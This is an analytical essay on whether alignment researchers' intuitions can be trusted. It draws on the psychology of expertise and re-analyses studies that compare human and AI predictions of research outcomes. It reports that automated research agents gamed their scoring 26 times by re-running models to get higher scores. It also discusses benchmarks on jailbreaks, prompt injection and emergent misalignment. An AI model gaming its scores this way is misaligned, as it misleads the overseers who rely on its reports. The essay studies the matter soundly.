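# Whether alignment researchers' intuitions can be trusted

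## What Kahneman and Klein say makes intuition trustworthy

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems don't. They often act on judgments they cannot fully explain. For example, a researcher might read fifty of a language model's answers to a safety test, find nothing wrong with any single answer, and still be convinced that the model would behave worse outside the test. She might then spend two weeks looking for the problem. Psychologists call a judgment like hers intuitive, because it came to mind without her being able to say what prompted it.

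Alignment researchers use intuition in five kinds of judgment. They guess which method will work before anyone has run the experiment. They predict how fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, will change a model's behaviour. They decide from test results whether a model is misaligned. They choose which project is worth a year of work, using a sense they call research taste. And they judge whether a method that works on today's systems will still work on more capable ones. Some of these judgments may be as good as an experienced doctor's, and others may be no better than guessing.

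Psychologists have asked for decades whether intuition can be trusted in other professions, and the best-known answer comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had mostly studied professionals whose intuition was very good. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that a person's intuition deserves trust when the person works in a setting regular enough to be partly predictable and has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. They give very little weight to how confident the person feels.

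### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people doing their jobs. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them.

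Klein and his colleagues applied this idea to fire crews to learn how commanders make good decisions with no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two the researchers had expected. A commander would picture carrying out the plan in the building in front of him and go ahead if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, he tried to fix it, and he turned to the next most plausible plan only when he could not. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. Even in this showcase example of expert intuition, the commander deliberately checks his hunch before acting on it.

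Another example comes from neonatal intensive care, where Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. By asking them about particular cases, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme. So a hunch may rest on real cues even when the person cannot explain it, and careful interviewing can sometimes identify them.

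Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, starts from the opposite experience. In 1955 he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He came out of each interview feeling that he knew the candidate and could tell how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling did not go away, and he named it the illusion of validity. In the same year he read a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had found that simple statistical formulas almost always predicted better than clinicians.

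Kahneman's first study in this tradition, run with Amos Tversky in 1969, tested scientists. Kahneman and Tversky asked sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in realistic research situations. The respondents relied on intuition and answered wrongly, failing to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that researchers should compute sample sizes instead of guessing them. The result suggests that scientific training doesn't repair intuition. Training had given these people a better method, but they did not use it when a number came to mind unprompted.

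### Recognition and its two conditions

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's 1992 definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, the nurse who senses an infection is doing the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired.

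Kahneman and Klein get their two conditions from the idea that intuition is recognition. There has to be something to recognise, and the judge has to have learned to recognise it.

The first condition is that the setting contains valid cues, which are observable signs stably related to the outcome being judged. Kahneman and Klein call a setting with enough of them a high-validity environment, which can more plainly be called a regular environment. The judge need not know what the cues are, just as a small child can reliably tell dogs from cats without being able to list the differences. Some settings very probably do contain valid cues. For example, a burning building is likely to show signs before it collapses, and a sick infant is likely to show signs before the illness is obvious. Stock picking lacks them, because if publicly available information could predict how a stock will do, traders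 would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. A stock picker therefore has almost nothing to learn from even twenty years of practice. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, in the same class as stock picking.

The second condition is that the judge has had "prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal". Feedback here means finding out whether a judgment was right. The amount of practice needed varies widely. By one estimate, chess mastery takes about 10,000 hours, while a child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to learn what a dog is. A judge can fail this condition even in a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage. The fire follows the same physics as any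 other, but the crew has never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Larrick and Feiler's (2015) research review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, reports that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy "calibration". Most people are much less calibrated: when they feel 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Larrick and Feiler attribute the forecasters' success to cues such as barometric pressure and wind patterns, which mean the same thing from one day to the next, and to making a prediction every day and learning within 24 hours whether it rained. A clinical psychologist, by comparison, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed.

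An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker counts as regular because players can learn to tell good bets from bad ones, although even the best player loses many hands. The same is true of any setting where the cues change the odds without determining the result. In such settings, a single right or wrong call is weak evidence about a judge's skill, so it takes a series of judgments to tell skill from luck.

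### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Quick feedback can do harm when it is misleading. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, introduced the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which experience teaches wrong intuitions. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that some patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with his fingers, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out. Each new case strengthened his belief in his intuition.

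The physician caused the outcome he took as confirmation. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes a milder version of this in sport. Selected athletes receive coaching, funding and starts, while rejected athletes often lose the chance to produce comparable evidence. A selector who looks back at how well the chosen athletes did is therefore partly seeing the effects of choosing them.

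In other settings, people see only part of the evidence. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired perform but learn nothing about the candidates they turned down, so they cannot tell whether the qualities they look for predict success. A retailer who sells out knows that demand exceeded the stock but not by how much, whereas a retailer with leftovers knows the exact size of the mistake. Over many months, this asymmetry leads people to underestimate demand, even after training and with money at stake for accuracy.

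Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later generalized the idea in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. They separate the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person applies what was learned. A learning environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. An environment can therefore be wicked even when its feedback is fast and accurate, because the lessons may not hold for the cases where the person applies them. This version is probably more useful for thinking about scientists, who often learn on problems that are easy to check and then apply the lesson to problems that are hard to check.

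### Which professions have skilled judgment

James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) had approached the question differently, by reviewing the evidence on experienced professionals one occupation at a time. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his classification.

| Experienced people judged well | Experienced people judged poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

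Shanteau then looked for what the tasks in each group had in common. His list included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. He also found that judges do better when the thing they judge does not keep changing, a factor Kahneman and Klein mention only in passing. A soil sample stays the same while the inspector looks at it, and next year's samples will resemble this year's, but a psychiatric patient or a market keeps changing. Shanteau thought this explained why decision researchers and cognitive psychologists had reached opposite views of experts. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while the psychologists had mostly studied people who work on static problems such as those in physics.

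There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the table to alignment researchers. First, physicists are in the first column, but the research that Larrick and Feiler describe is about how physicists solve physics problems, which is a different task from predicting which experiment will succeed. Second, developers replace their models every few months, so an alignment researcher may have only just learned how one model behaves when the next one arrives.

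### Fractionated expertise and false confidence

The third column of the table matters most for a job made up of many tasks, because a person can have real skill in some of them and none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule in professional life. Auditors are good with hard data such as accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced, although the two questions sound nearly alike.

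Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, tested experts on a task that was logically identical to one they were skilled at but lacked its familiar context. The experts performed much worse. They had apparently learned to respond to particular cues rather than to understand the problem in a general way that they could apply elsewhere.

People usually do not notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they have not. Kahneman's explanation is that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but little on their long-term ones, and the confidence they gain from the first carries over to the second. Klein has seen less of this among the people he studies. He observes that structural engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence,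 perhaps because their fields have standard methods and clear feedback, and because they suffer directly from their mistakes.

Kahneman and Klein say that confidence doesn't warn people when an intuition is unreliable, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. They illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but a few seconds of checking would show that it is five. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

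People often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, which psychologists call attribute substitution. When people are told that a graduating student named Julie could read fluently at four and are asked to guess her grade average, most quickly think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts university grades only weakly. Similarly, a researcher who asks herself whether a model is safe may have judged only whether its replies were polite.

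Confidence also tends to depend more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. Someone who has read ten write-ups of the same experiment may feel much surer than one experiment warrants. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to estimate the accuracy of a judgment, including one's own, is to look at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it.

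### The lens model

A piece of algebra makes the role of the environment exact. It goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model treats the judgment and the outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. Suppose that a researcher makes many predictions of how far fine-tuning will change a model, and that each time she has the same few cues in front of her, such as the number of training examples and the size of the model. An analyst can fit two weighted sums to her record. One predicts the actual change from the cues, and the other predicts her forecast from the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that connects them:

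r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes, and it measures her accuracy. It is 0 if her judgments are unrelated to what happens and 1 if they track it perfectly.
- Re is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is her consistency: the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best describes them. It falls if she weighs the same cues differently on different days.
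- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high if she gives the cues about the weights that they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue that nobody listed or two cues that matter only in combination.

In a setting with weak cues (Re = 0.4), a fairly good judge with G = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 would achieve r = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22. If she became perfectly consistent, Rs would be 1 and r would rise to 0.32. If she also weighted every cue correctly, r would reach 0.40, the most that these cues allow.

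| | Fairly good judge (G 0.8, Rs 0.7) | Same judge, perfectly consistent | Perfect use of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cues (Re 0.4) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Strong cues (Re 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The fairly good judge in the second row is more accurate than the perfect user of the cues in the first, so anyone who compared only their results would pick the wrong person as the expert. C allows a judge to beat the ceiling, Re, by noticing something missing from the analyst's list of cues. The neonatal nurses may have done this before anyone had written down their cues.

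Karelaia and Hogarth collected these numbers from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks (the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249). The averages were 0.55 for accuracy, 0.81 for matching, 0.80 for consistency, 0.79 for predictability and 0.05 for C. So people were fairly good at these tasks, but gained little from cues outside the analysts' lists.

One of their findings is in tension with Kahneman and Klein, who stress how hard it is for people to detect weak regularities. Neither matching nor consistency rose with predictability (the correlations were −0.01 and 0.08). People in noisy tasks weighted the cues about as well as people in predictable ones, and were less accurate because the cues were less informative. This is probably because in most of these studies the experimenter gave people the cues, so they didn't have to do the hardest part, which is finding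 them. Matching also dropped from 0.88 to 0.71 once there were more than three cues. A researcher reading a model's answers has no list of cues and has far more than three things to notice.

### What the test leaves open

The two conditions show where skill can form, but not who has it. Kahneman and Klein expect skill to develop eventually in people "of sufficient talent", so others may work for years in a good environment and learn little. Reputation is a doubtful substitute for a record of performance. Naturalistic researchers often pick their experts by asking colleagues, but Larrick and Feiler, who insist on superior and reproducible performance, note that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their later performance. Records can mislead too, because luck will give some people impressive ones even where no one can develop skill.

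The test also applies only to intuition. If a researcher predicts that a method will fail and gives a calculation that shows why, others can check the steps whether or not the environment is regular. The statisticians in the 1969 study would have been right about sample sizes if they had calculated them. Larrick and Feiler's main amendment to the account is that much of what experts know did not come from personal feedback. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, so they can acquire sound judgment about illnesses that would be very hard to learn about from their own cases. But the shared knowledge has to be sound, and for centuries doctors passed on bloodletting with great confidence.

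Kahneman and Klein never say how regular an environment must be for intuition to be trustworthy, and they disagree about the middle ground. In a later interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far from hopeless, and that executives should listen to their intuitions about them. Kahneman was warier. He would trust experts on things they had dealt with many times, as a surgeon has with a common operation, but much less on problems that are close to unique. Many research decisions lie in this middle ground. The two agreed more about what to do with a hunch. Klein said that people should examine a gut feeling deliberately, as a data point, rather than simply act on it, and Kahneman would postpone intuition for as long as possible. Both recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed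 and writes down why.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of feedback people need. The phrase "rapid and unequivocal" suggests that learning the outcome is enough, but Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, meaning how the cues relate to the outcome. *Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* lists common claims about decision making that Klein himself disputes, including the claim that people learn to decide better from feedback on the consequences of their actions. This would mean that a researcher learns more from knowing why an experiment failed than from knowing that it failed.

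Other critics object to the vocabulary. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* summarises the view of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who defines intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has reasons the person is unaware of. By that definition a newcomer's hunch is not an intuition, whereas Kahneman and Klein call it an unskilled intuition. Gigerenzer's practical advice is much the same as theirs, since he also holds that good intuitions are specific to one domain and need extensive training with feedback. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, written for people in business, points out that a field in which cases vary a great deal can still give accurate feedback. Variation among research problems is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss researchers' intuitions.

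## Guessing which method will work

Guesses about which method will work are the easiest of the five kinds of judgment to check. A researcher can run two methods on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) and see which scores higher. But she can rarely do this for every idea. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, and each expert spent more than 100 hours. When testing an idea takes that long, researchers have to drop most ideas without trying them, and they often decide which to drop by intuition.

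### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this intuition in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from conference papers. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model, which means tricking it into answering requests it should refuse. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, which reported results for each. The judge read a description of each method and predicted which would perform better. When a paper reported several benchmarks, the method that won on most of them counted as better.

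Wen and colleagues compared human experts with a language-model system. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a program that looks up related papers. They tested it only on papers that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model could not remember the results. People also checked the test pairs by hand and corrected mistakes, such as a "win" on a measure where a lower score is better.

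The abstract gives 1,585 pairs for the full test set, while a later group that obtained the set from Wen and colleagues counts 1,750. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with humans, because the experts judged only 45 pairs, all from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of the 25 experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per judgment, for a total of 225 judgments and about 34 hours. The panel's answer on each pair was the majority's choice.

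| Judge | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | (see below) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

On the full test set, the system was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that it beats human experts "by a large margin", and at first sight the experts seem to have done no better than chance.

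### How much 45 pairs can show

The margin is seven pairs. We can judge whether that is large from the standard error of each accuracy, which measures how far a score would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of similar pairs. For an accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n).

- Experts: √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) = 0.075
- System: √(0.644 × 0.356 / 45) = 0.071
- Difference between them: √(0.075² + 0.071²) = 0.103

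The difference of 0.156 is about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the system and the panel were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The 95% interval for the system's advantage runs from about −5 points to +36 points.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although the system and the panel judged the same pairs. A stricter method, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. The system must have won seven more of those than the panel did. That difference would pass the usual 5% threshold only if there were nine or fewer such pairs among the 45, for example eight won by the system and one by the panel. Two independent judges with these accuracies would be expected to differ in this way on about 23.

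The study would have needed about 155 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The methodologists whom Kahneman and Tversky questioned in 1969 made the same mistake about sample size.

Wen and colleagues also deliberately gave the experts a hard subset of the pairs. Their own system got 77% on the whole test set but 64.4% on this subset. The experts' 48.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often they would be right about an ordinary pair of methods, and the test didn't measure whether they could reliably spot a hopeless idea in an easy pair.

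The figure for the best experts has a different problem. Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs on which they then reported the accuracy, and someone always comes first, even in a group with no skill. If the 25 experts divided the work evenly, five of them judged the same nine pairs on each topic. Five people guessing at random would get 4.5 of the nine right on average, but the best of the five would average 6.2, or 69%, which is more than the 60.0% the best experts scored. The exact benchmark depends on how the work was shared, and it drops if the experts tend to agree with each other, but 60.0% is no evidence that anyone on the panel had skill.

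The typical expert was probably not much better than chance at judging hard pairs from a written description in nine minutes. A majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges if they have some skill. For example, if five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. By the same calculation, the top of the panel's interval, 63%, would correspond to individual experts who are right about 57% of the time. The data are also compatible with the experts having no skill.

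### Agreement among the experts

The individual experts agreed with the majority of their own panel 75.1% of the time. This figure would be high even if everybody guessed, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so it is not good evidence that the experts were drawing on real knowledge.

Suppose that five people each flip a coin to choose between methods A and B. There are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes.

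| Split | Outcomes | Share of the panel in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 10 | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 60% |

The average share in the majority is (2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 68.75%, and the share can never fall below 60%. The 75.1% figure should therefore be compared with 68.75%, which it exceeds by about six points.

Those six points are probably not luck, since the agreement of a panel of coin-flippers over 45 pairs would typically vary by less than two points. So the experts did share some sense of which methods would win. Any one expert had roughly a 71% chance of leaning towards the method that experts tended to favour in a pair, compared with 50% for a coin-flipper. But the method they tended to favour was the wrong one about as often as the right one.

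The experts may have learned the same wrong cues. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may prefer ideas that look fancy, for example because they are mathematically complex, whether or not they work. The choice of pairs could also explain the result. Selecting difficult pairs tends to collect cases where the obvious choice loses, and experts who share good intuitions will then be wrong together. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the experts' agreement was not evidence of whether they were right.

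### What the trained model's success implies

The study's strongest result is that the language model, reading only descriptions, picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 pairs. The standard error is about one percentage point, so luck can't explain a score this far above chance. That accuracy is possible only if the descriptions contain valid cues. In the terms of the lens model, the environment is fairly predictable. Kahneman and Klein's condition about cues therefore seems to be met, at least for methods that appear in papers and that a benchmark can score.

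However, a cue can be valid in this dataset without being something a researcher would call insight. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking a language model, 500 times, to propose a difference between a few methods the system had preferred and a few it had not. They kept 289 of the proposed features. For each one, they split the test pairs into those where the feature pointed to the winner and those where it pointed to the loser. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% in the first group and 68.5% in the second. For 255 of the 289 features, accuracy was at least 62% even in the second group.

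The other 34 included complexity and specialisation. The system tends to pick the more complex method and the one more closely tied to a particular task, so it is less accurate when the simpler or more general method wins. Even then it was right about 61% of the time.

Another worry is that both methods come from the same paper. Authors usually propose one method and include the other for comparison, and they rarely publish a paper in which their own method loses. A judge who can tell which method is the authors' own might do well without knowing anything about what works. Authors presumably describe their own method in more detail, and one of the 289 features records which description is more detailed. The system scored 77.9% when the winner had the more detailed description and 70.6% when it did not. The small drop suggests that the system isn't just picking the more detailed description,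 although there may be subtler signs of authorship.

The best check would use ideas that nobody has published. Wen and colleagues tried this with 35 new ways of prompting language models, about half proposed by a language model and the rest by NLP researchers. Expert researchers then implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. After dropping ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each consisting of a new idea and the baseline it was meant to beat. Their system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. The system should also be compared with the simple rule of always picking the baseline, which would have scored well too if most of the new ideas failed.

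### Why experience may not teach this

If the cues exist and the experts mostly missed them, the likely explanation is poor feedback. Researchers learn the outcomes of very few ideas. At 103.4 hours per idea, someone who did nothing else would learn the outcomes of about 19 ideas in a 2,000-hour working year. The 6,000 pairs used to train the system would represent several hundred years of such work. The outcomes also arrive weeks after the hunch and are often unclear, because an idea can fail through a bug or a badly chosen setting.

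Researchers also learn from other people's results, as Larrick and Feiler stress. But most published results are successes, so a reader sees many methods that beat their baselines and almost none that were abandoned. Like Larrick and Feiler's hiring managers, she may learn what a successful method looks like on paper without learning that unsuccessful ones look the same.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 learned from published papers too. The difference may be in how it learned. During fine-tuning, the model had to produce an answer for each pair, and the training procedure corrected it immediately, thousands of times over. This is very close to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. A researcher reading a paper typically sees the method and its results together, often in the abstract, so she never commits to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Afterwards, she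 can easily feel that she would have expected the result.

If researchers guess poorly because they rarely get feedback, the remedy is easy. They could cover up the results, write down a guess, and then check it. An experiment could test this by giving researchers several hundred pairs of methods, showing the answer after each guess, and measuring whether they improve. If they did not, the feedback explanation would be less plausible, and it would seem more likely that the useful cues are too faint or too numerous for people to learn.

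The test may also have been unfair to the experts. In their own work, researchers judge an idea using its code, a small trial run and their memory of what went wrong last time, as well as a description. Losing that context may have hurt their judgment, as it did for the experts whom Green, Rao and Rothschild tested. An expert who does no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs might still have useful hunches about the methods she has spent years running, and this study doesn't measure those hunches.

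### A larger set of pairs

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale but without human judges. They built 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. Each question concerned a single benchmark, whereas Wen and colleagues had taken a majority over several, which can hide that a method is better at one thing and worse at another. The two methods also no longer had to come from the same paper, so recognising which one the authors were promoting would help a judge less.

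Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Mule and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in both orders. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the better method both times, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%.

| Model | Accuracy on 869 test pairs (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without training on pairs | 20.1% |
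| The same model, allowed to reason first | 25.3% |
| GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to give only the answer | 77.1% |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate when the two methods were further apart on the leaderboard, as we would expect if it had learned real cues. It got 70.9% of the pairs right when the methods were about one standard deviation apart, and about 85% when they were two or three apart. GPT-5 did no better on the wide gaps than on the narrow ones.

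The best of the fine-tuned models also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set without any training on it, which suggests that the two groups found some of the same regularities even though they built their datasets differently. The skill carried over less well to other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, every fine-tuned model scored below 50%, as did GPT-5. That is still about twice what guessing would achieve, but far below 77%. Cues that predict success in one part of machine learning seem to be only partly useful in another, so a researcher's record in one area is limited evidence about their hunches elsewhere.

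Some of the cues would also be no use to a researcher. All but one of the trained models leaned towards the more recent method on the easiest pairs. That guess is often right, since newer methods tend to beat older ones, but it can't help a researcher choose between two equally new ideas.

Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their choices, but explaining didn't help. The model that gave only an answer scored 77.1%, while the best one that produced coherent reasons scored 71.4%. Another version drifted into empty justifications, such as claiming that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A third stopped giving reasons partway through training. These results look a lot like Simon's account of intuition as recognition. They also mean a researcher can't learn much from these models by reading their explanations.

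### Remedies for known alignment failures

The studies so far ask people to choose between two finished ideas, but researchers must first come up with an idea. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measures how well they do this in alignment research. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chen and Wen had both worked on the 2025 study. The new study looks for training methods that reduce each of ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and obeying jailbreaks.

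Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers picked the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to design a remedy, specifying the training objective and data. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained a small language model with it three times.

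Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked together on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, posted it for the other agents to see, and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions.

Both sides faced the same score. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

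closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares. Because this multiplies the shares together before taking the root, a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 27%. A method also got zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and on three of them no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. So experienced researchers often proposed something that did not work on the first try, even when they had a full day to think and were working on the problem they were most confident about. The harsh scoring is partly responsible, since an idea that helped on most of the benchmarks could still score zero.

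Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the two sides had very different numbers of attempts. The competing researchers submitted a design and never learned how it scored, so they could not adjust it. The automated result is the best of about 150 scored methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, and the agents sometimes exploited this. Chen and colleagues caught 26 cases in which an agent re-ran the same model to try for a higher score.

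This advantage is easy to underestimate. Suppose human and automated ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, with scores following a bell curve. The best of 150 automated ideas would then score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four human ideas, roughly the number the humans had per failure, would score about one. The agents would win nearly every time even though their ideas were no better on average.

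The timing fits this reading. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the ability check, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake it. At a steady rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, they needed about 27 attempts to beat the best of a handful of human ideas. Their advantage may come less from better hunches than from learning within the hour whether each one was right. Only the automated researchers met the condition about feedback. Removing some of that feedback seemed to hurt them. When the agents could no longer read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

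#### Starting from a human idea

A researcher's hunch might still be a useful starting point, even if it needs a lot of fixing. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 new runs, each starting from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

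Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each type of team. The mixed teams began with a wider variety of methods, but within about 20 attempts they converged on the same few as the other teams.

The researchers may still have been good at choosing a general approach. Every run began with a review of the published literature, so the agents already had access to much of what the researchers knew. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as the target. They differed in the details, such as which examples to concentrate on and how to stop the model from contradicting users by reflex. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that experienced researchers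 may be able to pick a promising family of methods without being able to predict which version will work. When a trial takes half an hour of computing, running trials is a better way to find out which version works.

Chen and colleagues note that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading laboratories may have more time, resources and incentive to develop a good idea. The study's findings also apply only to failures that already have benchmarks, because without one the agents would have no score to improve.

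#### Cues that mislead even with fast feedback

Complexity was a misleading cue in the automated runs, which produced 1,601 methods in total. More complex methods tended to score higher across a run, but the agents' methods became both more complex and better over time. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A researcher whose projects have grown more elaborate as she has become better at her job could easily conclude, wrongly, that complexity helps. Wen and colleagues' system had a similar leaning towards complexity, and they suspect that human reviewers do too.

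The choice of benchmark can also mislead. In one experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document it is reading. They saw scores from only one benchmark, on which the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on the second it left the model slightly worse than no training would have. Chen and colleagues got a similar result on jailbreaks, and found it hard to predict which benchmark's lessons would transfer. The agents' benchmark gave fast and accurate feedback, but it was still a wicked environment in the sense of Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer. Someone who developed her intuitions on it would have become good at predicting its scores and mistaken that for understanding prompt injection.

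## Predicting what training will do to a model's behaviour

Developers usually find out whether a fine-tuning dataset has side effects by training a model on it and then examining the model. Until then, they have to rely on the judgment of people who read the data. The best-known test of this judgment came about by accident.

### Emergent misalignment

In late 2024, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it could report doing so. When they asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a much lower score than the original GPT-4o did. Evans told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned and began asking it open-ended questions unrelated to code.

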